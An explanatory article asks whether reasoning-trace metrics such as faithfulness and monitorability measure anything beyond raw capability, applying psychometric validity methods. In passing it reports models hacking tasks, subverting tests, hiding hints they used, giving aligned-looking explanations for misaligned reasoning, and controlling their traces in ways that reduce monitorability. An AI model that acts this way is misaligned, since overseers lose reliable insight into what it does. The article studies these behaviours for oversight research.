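# Do reasoning quality metrics measure anything beyond raw capability?

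## What do reasoning quality metrics claim to measure?

Reasoning quality metrics are scores that researchers assign to the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer. Some measure whether the steps are correct. Others measure how closely the steps match the process that produced the answer, or how easily a reader could detect misbehaviour from them. Researchers and AI companies often present these scores as evidence that a model is safe or trustworthy, in addition to evidence that its answers are correct. It is uncertain how much the scores add, because a more capable model may write better-looking steps as well as better answers.

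### Models, benchmarks and traces

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which a training algorithm adjusts to reduce errors on a very large body of text. Researchers usually test what a trained model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and reporting its accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to treating such a result as the ability itself. A model can do well on a mathematics benchmark because the questions were in its training data, and errors in the answer key can lower a good model's score.

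Models also differ in scale, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) breaks down into the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset in tokens, and compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. When developers increase all three in the right proportions, errors in next-token prediction fall smoothly along a power law, which researchers call a scaling law. Larger models tend to do better on many benchmarks at once. Kearns finds that scale is such a strong predictor that statistical estimates of a particular ability are often proxies for parameter count.

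Models improve with size, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training (further training that refines a model after its initial training on general data) and from extra computation when the model is used, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Much of that extra computation goes into the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, also called its chain of thought. The experts illustrate this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube" and defends the choice. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on a coffee bean. This answer is correct, but its trace includes the illogical claim that the pencil and the candle fit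 well *because* height and drowning have little to do with them.

Special markers separate the trace from the response that follows it (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, *ReasonIF*, 2025). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that when developers reward only the final answer, training changes the trace only to the extent that the trace helps the model reach a rewarded answer. This procedure doesn't require the trace to be a true account of how the model reached its answer, or even to be correct.

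### Four properties under one name

People say "reasoning quality" and mean at least four different things.

A trace has step validity if its steps are correct and follow from one another, whether or not the model relied on them to reach its answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, recommend checking this mechanically where possible, by redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying an agent's tool calls. They treat a judge with a rubric as a weaker fallback. Step validity matters most to people who will use the steps themselves, such as a student learning from a worked solution or an engineer whose software agent acts on early steps before it reaches later ones.

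Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually determined the model's answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing it by altering a step on which the answer ought to depend and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers at Anthropic instead slipped hints into test questions and, in the cases where the model had used the hint, counted how often the trace mentioned it. Among early reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. An auditor who wants to know why a model recommended a treatment needs a faithful trace, because a medical argument that played no part in the recommendation doesn't explain it, even if the argument is sound.

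Papers define "faithfulness" differently, so two faithfulness scores may have little in common. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) counts a trace as faithful only if it is also procedurally correct, which makes step validity part of the definition. In *GRACE* (2026), a faithful step is one that stays true to the source text in the prompt.

Monitorability is how well an observer who reads the trace can predict or detect a property of the model's behaviour. The observer is often a second language model. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe three kinds of test, from a suite that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025:

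- Researchers change the model's input, confirm that its behaviour changes, and ask whether the monitor can infer a matching change in the reasoning.
- Researchers set problems where every solution must pass through one of a few known routes, such as a named theorem, and check that the monitor finds one of them.
- Researchers set tasks where the outcome settles what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have subverted the tests, and the monitor should find evidence of it.

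Korbak and colleagues want monitors that flag suspicious behaviour so that people can block or review it. They ask developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, and to consider them when deciding whether to deploy. A trace does not have to be fully faithful for this to work. Models exploiting a flaw in a task have written "Let's hack" in their traces, and a line like that helps a monitor even if the trace omits most of the computation behind it.

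The fourth property is the trace's agreement with stated values or instructions, sometimes called trace-level alignment. Kwon and colleagues gave six open models instructions for their traces, such as to reason in a particular language, avoid commas or stay under a word limit, and used software to check compliance. On average, 15.6% of traces complied, compared with 57.3% of final responses given the same instructions. Similarly, *MoReBench* (2025) evaluates the procedure of a model's moral reasoning as well as its outcome. Users want this property so that they can control the trace, for example to keep it in a language they can read, in a format that software can audit, or in line with a code of conduct. A compliant trace is weak evidence of how the model will act. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models can act on misaligned reasoning while giving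 explanations that look aligned.

### One sum, four traces

A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 15 pens. How many are left? The answer is 69. The four traces below are invented.

| Trace | Text | Answer | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and used | 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 = 69. | 69 | The two steps |
| Sound but unused | 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 = 69. | 69 | An answer key left in the prompt |
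| Flawed with a right answer | 7 × 12 = 74. 74 − 15 = 69. | 69 | Two slips that cancel |
| Sound until a final slip | 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 = 79. | 79 | The two steps, the second one wrong |

The first two traces are identical, so a grader that checks step validity must give them the same score. Telling them apart requires an experiment. If we replace 84 with 85 in each and let the model continue, the first answer changes to 70 and the second stays at 69. In the third trace, the model fails to carry a ten in the multiplication, then fails to subtract one from the tens digit when it borrows in the subtraction, and the errors cancel. Both steps are invalid, but the trace may still be faithful if that is how the model reached 69. The last trace has the same borrowing error, but no other error cancels it.

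Accuracy gives the first three traces full marks and the last one zero. It doesn't distinguish a model that worked out the sum from one that copied the answer or got lucky, and it ranks the lucky model above one that got half its steps right. A step checker would rank those two the other way around. A monitor for use of the answer key would fail on the second trace, which contains no sign of it. All four traces, including the one with the wrong answer, follow the instruction to avoid commas.

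The odd cases have counterparts in real models. Barez and colleagues cite research showing that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining something like a lookup table for sums of about that size with other features that do the addition. When asked for its method, however, the model describes the one taught in school. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when a model's internal state settles on an answer with when the answer appears in the trace. The two coincide on only about three-fifths of steps, and on some tasks the model seems to commit to an answer well before the trace states it. Early commitment is what we would expect if the later steps had no effect on the answer, but it does not prove this, since the model could be checking its work.

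Models often reach right answers after wrong steps, at least on a strict count. In *GRACE*, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reach the correct answer, sometimes because the model falls back on memorised knowledge and sometimes because it corrects itself later. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that computes a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct 13. How much this matters depends on what counts as a flaw. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 traces that had a correct answer and a reasoning error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not change the conclusion. Only two had a failure in the argument for the answer. A metric that penalises all 24 equally is partly measuring errors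 that do not undermine that argument.

### When a stronger model scores higher on everything

Suppose a company trains a larger model and its accuracy goes up. The model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, so its step validity also goes up. It writes more orderly text that a monitor can follow more easily, and it follows instructions better, including those about its reasoning trace. It may mention hints more often because it keeps better track of what is in the prompt. All the metrics improve, though nobody has done anything to make the model more honest or easier to oversee. Researchers have found some evidence for this concern in safety benchmarks that largely track general capability and a faithfulness score that tracks accuracy.

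Capability can also lower a score. In the experiment with the pens, a strong model might detect that 85 is wrong and answer 69. The test would then count its trace as unused, even though the model had only corrected an error.

Researchers usually look for such a link with a correlation across models. Each model is a point on a graph, with its capability on one axis and its metric score on the other. The coefficient r runs from −1 (a falling straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a rising straight line). A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so one extreme model cannot dominate it. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that is explained by a straight-line prediction from the other, so an r of 0.8 explains 64% of the variation and leaves 36% unexplained.

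Kwon and colleagues report a correlation of 0.863 between accuracy and how well reasoning traces follow instructions for Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Each data point is one of five sources of questions, all put to that one model. Its traces follow instructions less on the sources where it also gets more answers wrong. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether more accurate models have traces that follow instructions better.

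A developer that reports a safety gain in a more capable model has trouble showing what caused it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI points to changes in its training data and in its grading during training, which may well explain the drop. But Astra is also more capable, and a better programmer gets stuck less often and so has less occasion to cheat. Comparing the two models cannot show how much of the drop came from training changes and how much from ability. The distinction matters because a gain that comes only from ability offers little protection where ability is the source of the danger.

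OpenAI also reported that Astra's monitorability had fallen, so monitorability does not simply rise with capability. It may still depend on capability, but fall as capability rises, since OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling its own reasoning trace, which is itself an ability.

People choosing a model also need to know whether a reasoning score measures more than accuracy. NIST, the US standards institute, took public comments until 31 March 2026 on draft guidance for automated benchmark evaluations, which is partly intended to inform decisions about which AI systems to buy. A hospital comparing two equally accurate models would want a reasoning score to show which model's mistakes are easier for a doctor to catch. If the score only measures accuracy, it can't help the hospital choose between them. If one model is more accurate, the hospital would count that advantage twice,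 mistaking the higher reasoning score for separate evidence of trustworthiness. The hospital may also be unable to check what the score measures. Kwon and colleagues left Claude and OpenAI's o-series out of their tests because, as of October 2025, the companies' interfaces did not provide the traces the analysis required.

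## What would show that a metric measures something other than capability?

Psychologists have had this problem for about a century. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they infer them from test scores, and a test with a new name sometimes turns out to measure the same thing as the old ones. Psychometrics, the study of how to build and check such tests, has methods for detecting this. These methods carry over to language models fairly directly. Each model takes the place of a person and gets a score on every test, and researchers look at how the scores vary together.

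### Constructs and the predictions around them

A construct is a property, such as reasoning ability or honesty, that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from measurements. An employer can check a test meant to predict sales by comparing its scores with actual sales. Honesty has no such outcome to compare scores with, and neither does faithfulness, because nobody has a full record of what determined a model's answer. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test when no such outcome is available.

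Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn that they have failed a psychology exam. The test's author might think that it measures proneness to anxiety, but ambitious students would sweat too, so it could equally measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The low correlation with career aims is informative only because it should be high if the test measured ambition, so it counts against that explanation.

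Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers have to state enough of the network for others to derive predictions and check them. A simple network for faithfulness might imply that models with high scores change their answers when someone alters a step in the trace, and that people who have read these models' traces can better predict the models' answers to a modified question.

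The network should also include a prediction of how strongly the metric correlates with the capability score, a single number per model that summarises its results on many ability benchmarks. A moderate correlation between faithfulness and capability would be unsurprising, because a model that can't keep track of its own working will struggle to report it. A correlation of 0.95 would suggest that the faithfulness metric measures little besides capability. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about intelligence tests. Test designers choose questions that older children answer better, but a question that correlated 0.95 with age among elementary school pupils would be suspect, because it would be measuring little except age.

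A correlation can limit how much of a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of its reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. Similarly, if a faithfulness score correlates 0.80 with capability, then at least 64% of its reliable variance has nothing to do with faithfulness, but only if faithfulness is defined as independent of capability.

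When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor check of either. Cronbach and Meehl let test developers blame the theory if they then build a better one and collect new data, but say that people who only use the test should treat the failure as a reason to stop using it.

### The failure of social intelligence tests

A new test needs both convergent validity, evidence that it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity, evidence that it is distinguishable from measures of other constructs. Campbell and Fiske (1959) drew this distinction in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else, as in their classic case of social intelligence.

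Early twentieth-century psychologists proposed that the ability to understand and deal with people was separate from the ability to handle ideas. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test tried to measure this social ability. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike compared its subtests with those of a companion test of general mental ability, the Mental Alertness Test. Campbell and Fiske examined six of these subtests. Three came from the social test and covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states. The other three came from the Mental Alertness Test and covered learning ability, comprehension and vocabulary.

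The social subtests correlated only 0.23, 0.30 and 0.31 with one another. Their correlations with the mental alertness subtests were higher, averaging 0.36. Vocabulary scores predicted how well someone would recognise mental states (0.47) better than scores for sense of humour (0.31) or memory for faces (0.23) did. The mental alertness subtests correlated reasonably well with one another, at 0.38 to 0.58. Thorndike's own analysis of all ten subtests was consistent with these results.

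These results show that this test failed to measure social intelligence as a separate ability, possibly because its subtests relied on memory, reading and vocabulary. They don't show that social intelligence doesn't exist, and a test that used a different procedure might have done better. A language model that grades other models' written traces could have a similar weakness, since it may give fluent text higher scores whatever property it is grading.

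### An invented matrix for accuracy and faithfulness

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Scores from the same method tend to correlate for that reason alone, which is called a method effect. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but their ratings of honesty correlated only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. It is more likely that classmates gave the children they liked high marks for everything than that polite children are honest.

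Researchers need at least two traits and two methods to separate the effects of traits from those of methods. They measure each trait with each method, and the table of correlations between these measurements is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The one below is an invented example. Its traits are accuracy and faithfulness, and its methods are a hint test and a second language model acting as a judge. The hint test measures accuracy on questions without hints, and measures faithfulness as the share of used hints that the model's trace mentions. The judge rates whether the answers are correct and whether the traces seem to reflect how the model reached them.

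| | Accuracy (hint test) | Faithfulness (hint test) | Accuracy (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (hint test) | 0.70 | | |
| Accuracy (judge) | **0.65** | 0.50 | |
| Faithfulness (judge) | 0.55 | **0.30** | 0.60 |

The bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske have four requirements for a matrix like this:

- Measures of the same trait should correlate clearly above zero. Accuracy does well at 0.65. Faithfulness is weak at 0.30.
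- They should correlate more highly than measures that share neither trait nor method, which here stand at 0.55 and 0.50. Accuracy passes and faithfulness fails.
- They should also correlate more highly than measures of different traits that share a method, here 0.70 and 0.60. Accuracy beats one of these and loses to the other. Faithfulness loses to both.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method researchers use. This needs at least three traits, so the example can't test it.

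The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which marketing researchers introduced in 2015, condenses such comparisons into one number. It is the average correlation between measures of different traits, divided by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each trait. The four cross-trait correlations average 0.5875, so:

HTMT = 0.5875 / √(0.65 × 0.30) = 0.5875 / 0.442 = 1.33

The usual limit for the ratio is 0.85, though some researchers allow 0.90. Faithfulness fails because its two measures agree with each other less than either agrees with accuracy. Shared methods explain some of this, since pairs with a common method correlate 0.65 on average and pairs without one correlate 0.525. But the ratio is still 1.19 when we leave out the pairs with a common method. If the cross-trait correlations stayed the same, the two faithfulness measures would have to correlate at about 0.74 to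 bring the ratio under 0.85. The same calculation for Thorndike's six subtests gives 0.99.

Rönkkö and Cho (2022) prove in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* that HTMT estimates the correlation between two traits after correcting for measurement error. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so a value of 1.33 suggests that an assumption behind the estimate is false, most likely the assumption that both faithfulness scores measure one thing. Perhaps one score is good and the other is bad, or "faithfulness" covers two different properties. The matrix doesn't show which of these is true, and 1.33 doesn't prove that faithfulness is just accuracy. The matrix does show that these two scores together aren't evidence of a trait separate from accuracy.

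A matrix can also leave the source of a shared pattern unclear. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, 61% of the systematic variance came from a general factor shared by all the scores, and under 12% came from whether the questions were mechanical or electrical. The general factor might have been practical experience in a workshop, or skill at multiple-choice tests, since every question used that format. Campbell and Fiske considered it uninterpretable without more varied methods. Language model benchmarks that share a question format can raise the same doubt.

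### Why noise looks like independence

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not measurement error. If models' faithfulness scores move around a lot when researchers rerun the same test, much of the apparent difference between models is error. Error pulls correlations towards zero, so an unreliable metric looks more independent of capability than it is. The standard correction is:

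corrected r = r / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

Suppose a faithfulness score with a reliability of 0.70 correlates 0.60 with a capability score whose reliability is 0.80. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.60 / √0.56, or 0.80, and the shared variance rises from 36% to 64%.

The correction matters most for the least reliable metrics. A "faithfulness" score that measured only capability and noise, with a reliability of 0.25, would correlate at about 0.47 with a capability score whose reliability was 0.90. Its developer could truthfully report that the capability score does not explain more than three-quarters of the variation in the metric. But all of that unexplained variation would be due to measurement noise, and the corrected correlation would be 1.

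If we give each model a random number and call it a faithfulness score, its expected correlation with capability is zero, so it will usually pass any check that requires only a low correlation. Correcting for unreliability can't expose the problem, because the score's reliability is zero and the formula would divide by zero. A retest can, since the second set of random numbers won't match the first. But a metric can be reliable and still not measure faithfulness. The number of letters in a model's name is perfectly reliable and probably has little to do with capability, but it lacks convergent validity because it wouldn't agree with hint tests or with experiments that alter a reasoning step. A low correlation with capability is therefore weak evidence that a metric measures something else until a developer has shown that the metric is reliable and agrees with other measures of the same construct.

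The choice of reliability estimate affects the answer too. Rönkkö and Cho note that a retest, a second rater and a comparison of questions within one test each capture a different kind of error. If researchers run the same judge twice, any consistent bias in that judge will count as reliable variance. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Two runs of one judge are very similar methods, while a judge and a hint test differ much more.

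### How separate is separate enough?

Rönkkö and Cho found that all the organisational studies they reviewed treated discriminant validity as a yes-or-no question. They propose a definition that allows for degrees, under which two measures have discriminant validity if the absolute value of their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs.

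The absolute value is what matters because a metric that correlates −0.95 with capability ranks models almost exactly as a capability score does, but in reverse order. The fall in monitorability that OpenAI reported therefore doesn't show whether monitorability is a separate property. To find out, we would need to know how closely it tracks capability across many models. Mixed signs can also distort methods that average correlations, such as HTMT, because 0.60 and −0.60 average to zero.

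The cut-off of 0.85 is a convention, and Rönkkö and Cho give examples in which it would lead to the wrong conclusion. Biological sex and gender identity may correlate above 0.99 in a population, but they are different things with different causes and consequences. Conversely, if one thermometer works only above freezing and another only below it, and each shows zero outside its range, their readings correlate at only about 0.45 even though both measure temperature. The same could easily happen with benchmarks. If one test is too hard for weak models and another is too easy for strong ones, their scores may correlate poorly even though both measure the same ability.

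Small samples add to the difficulty. Rönkkö and Cho recommend comparing the cut-off with a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, instead of a single estimate. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the true correlation could plausibly be zero or above the usual cut-off. The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, which is doubtful when several come from the same developer.

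### Prediction and experiment

A metric can correlate highly with capability and still be worth having. Incremental validity is the improvement in predicting an outcome when researchers add the metric to a capability score. Suppose that the outcome is how often human reviewers correctly anticipate a model's behaviour on a new task, and that capability alone correlates 0.50 with it, which explains 25% of the variation. Suppose also that a faithfulness metric correlates 0.80 with capability. What it adds depends on its own correlation with the outcome:

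| Metric's correlation with the outcome | Variation explained by capability and metric together | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 25% | none |
| 0.50 | 28% | 3 points |
| 0.70 | 50% | 25 points |

In the first row, the metric predicts the outcome only as well as we would expect from its overlap with capability (0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40). In the last row, adding the metric doubles the explained variation, even though the overlap is the same.

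Two noisy measures of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.80, would produce exactly the numbers in the middle row, because a second measure averages out some of the error in the first. A metric that measures only capability can therefore produce a small gain. The same problem affects partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two measures after controlling for a third.

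Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher decides what varies. For example, a researcher can give a judge two copies of a trace with identical steps, one ending in the right answer and the other in a wrong one. If the judge is supposed to grade only the steps before the answer, it should give both copies the same score. The researcher can then introduce a flaw into one of those steps without changing the answer, which should lower the score. A metric that passes both checks responds to the quality of the steps and not to the correctness of the answer, at least for changes of that kind. A correlation across models can't establish this, because models differ in many ways at once.

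Cronbach and Meehl thought it more informative to retest people after a deliberate intervention than after uncontrolled events. They mention studies in which people took the same test under different instructions, such as to tell the truth or to look good to an employer. If the scores vary widely, the test is a poor guide to how a person typically behaves. They also cite the argument that if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test score, the test is measuring something real, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Someone who trains a model to mention hints could apply the same standard by checking whether its traces also become more likely to mention influences that weren't part of the training.

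### How often benchmark authors check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity. The standard was not strict, since a coding benchmark could meet it by using realistic programming tasks. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

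Comparing a metric with similar benchmarks tests convergent validity. Testing discriminant validity requires comparing it with something it should differ from, and for a safety or reasoning metric the obvious candidate is a capability score. Many authors would struggle to say what their benchmark should differ from, because they haven't settled what it measures. Of the benchmarks with a defined target, 47.8% used a contested definition. This figure is approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

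The imbalance also appears when language models do the measuring, as when they judge traces. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading social science journals. For more than three-quarters of the tasks, researchers compared the model's output with another measure of the same concept, often human labels. They rarely checked any other aspect of validity, and for eight tasks they reported no validation. An LLM judge that agrees with human graders has passed a convergent test, but that agreement won't show whether both prefer traces with correct answers.

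Psychologists often don't follow their own advice either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Should benchmarks start from a nomological network?

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that benchmark authors should write down the nomological network before they write any questions. For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence at the bottom. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check the correlations. For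 example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and not with emotional intelligence. If the correlations don't match the predictions, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since the field has little experience in validating them.

One difficulty is that the theory describes people. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may occupy a different place among a language model's abilities, but argues that using a human theory keeps the word "reasoning" close to what readers will take it to mean. The difficulty is greatest for predictions of low correlation, which are the ones that matter for discriminant validity. Because scale raises many scores at once, reasoning and emotional intelligence scores may well correlate across models even if both tests are sound. A network for language models would have to include scale, and researchers can't take that part from human psychology.

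The psychologist Denny Borsboom raises a more basic objection. He holds that a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. On this view, "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that we don't yet know what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and that it can be useful to talk about capabilities without knowing this. If such a causal structure does exist, it should produce the predicted correlations, so checking for them is at least a necessary step.

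That reply works better for reasoning ability than for faithfulness. Calling a trace faithful is a claim about causes, which correlations between scores can't establish by themselves. But researchers can often test that claim directly, because they can alter a model's trace and rerun the model as many times as they like, which they can't do with a person's thoughts.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models. It sorts nine existing metrics under traits such as instability and alignment, and lists the method that goes with each. This is a classification, whereas Campbell and Fiske's matrix consists of measured correlations. Most of the methods also appear under only one trait, so the table doesn't cross traits with methods enough to separate their effects. The framework also excludes arithmetic, formal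 logic and code, where changing one character can reverse the meaning, so it can't be applied to many of the traces that reasoning metrics score.

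## How is capability measured, and can it be subtracted?

To find out whether a reasoning metric differs from capability, researchers must first measure capability. A single benchmark is too easily distorted, so they combine many into a capability score. They may then try to subtract capability by checking whether the metric still predicts anything among models with the same score. Researchers can build the score fairly well, but subtracting it often goes wrong, mainly because even a good score contains some error.

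### From a table of results to one number

A capability score starts as a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, turns such a table into one number per model in three steps:

1. Standardise each column by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model, whichever benchmark it comes from.
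2. Find the weights for which the weighted sum of the columns varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win. Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component.
3. Multiply each model's standardised results by the weights and add them up.

Suppose three benchmarks all correlate equally with one another. Each then gets a weight of 0.577. A model that scores 1.0, 0.5 and 1.2 standard deviations above average on them has a capability score of 0.577 × 2.7, or 1.56. Researchers have compared safety benchmarks against capability scores like this one.

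Researchers usually report how much of the variation in the whole table the first component explains. If *k* benchmarks all correlate *r* with one another, the share is:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With five benchmarks, the first principal component explains 92% of the variance if every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.9, 60% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if there is no correlation. Moderate correlations are therefore enough to produce a component that explains most of the variance.

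The method needs a complete table of benchmark scores, but real tables have many gaps. Developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models, and most old models are never tested on new benchmarks. Krakauer collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, which filled only 42% of the table. The main analysis uses the 19 models that had results on all of five well-known benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

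Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, deals with the gaps differently. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using whatever results exist. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for a model of a given ability. A curve of this kind has the form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

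A benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which a model scores 50% on it, and *a* sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one has a difficulty of 150, both with *a* = 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, for an average of 57%. Another model, tested only on the hard benchmark, also scores 27% there. Its average of 27% makes it look much worse, but the joint fit gives both models an ability of 140.

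The curve also accounts for how poorly a benchmark distinguishes models when they all score close to 0% or 100%. With standardised columns, a gain of five percentage points counts as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model's value can shift slightly when results for other models come in. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a value. The index also has the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would inflate a model's value, and a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is excellent in its field.

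The index is built on the assumption that one number per model is enough. With principal component analysis, a researcher can test this assumption by removing the first component and looking for a second one in what remains.

### One large factor and some smaller ones

Benchmarks on different subjects rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on another only slightly better than it predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, this is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure separate skills.

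Test scores correlate more strongly across language models than across people. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests, whereas human cognitive tests typically correlate 0.45 to 0.50. They estimate that a general factor, the single statistical dimension behind most of the differences between models, explains 66% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. The choice of tests may explain part of the gap, since many had hundreds of questions, which reduces noise, and none covered spatial ability. But even the six shortest tests correlated 0.63 on average.

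Other researchers have looked for a general factor in different collections of models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used models released between 2020 and early 2023. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used newer results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kearns used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that ran until March 2025, as did *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026).

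| Study | Models | Tests | Factors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three, explaining 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor explaining 66%, and a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One, explaining 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One, explaining 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five, the largest with 72% of the variance that the tests share |
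| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | A general factor, and one for each benchmark |

Krakauer's 90% could be high simply because newer models are better at everything. To check, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Krakauer then repeated the analysis on how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component still explained 77% of this remaining variation, so a model that scored above the line on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

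Benchmark scores also show some sign of a second dimension. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. The second component is only just larger than random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and completing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. A capability score does not capture these differences. A reasoning metric that happened to favour Claude models would therefore look partly independent of capability, even if it only reflected what Anthropic chose to train for.

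### Why the studies disagree on the number of factors

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers divide up the same variance. Burnell and colleagues spread it over several factors and let those factors correlate. Their three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, have correlations between 0.22 and 0.51. Their 27 tasks correlate 0.56 on average, so by the formula for the first component, that component explains at least 58% of the variance in their data as well. Their results are therefore compatible with a large general factor, even though they report that capabilities are "not monolithic".

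The results also depend on which tests a study includes. This study included language modelling tasks, which measure how well a model predicts the next token in ordinary text. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, tended to score lower on the language modelling factor (a correlation of −0.50) but higher on the reasoning factor (0.44). Most later benchmark collections don't include language modelling tasks, so studies that rely on those collections can't find this split.

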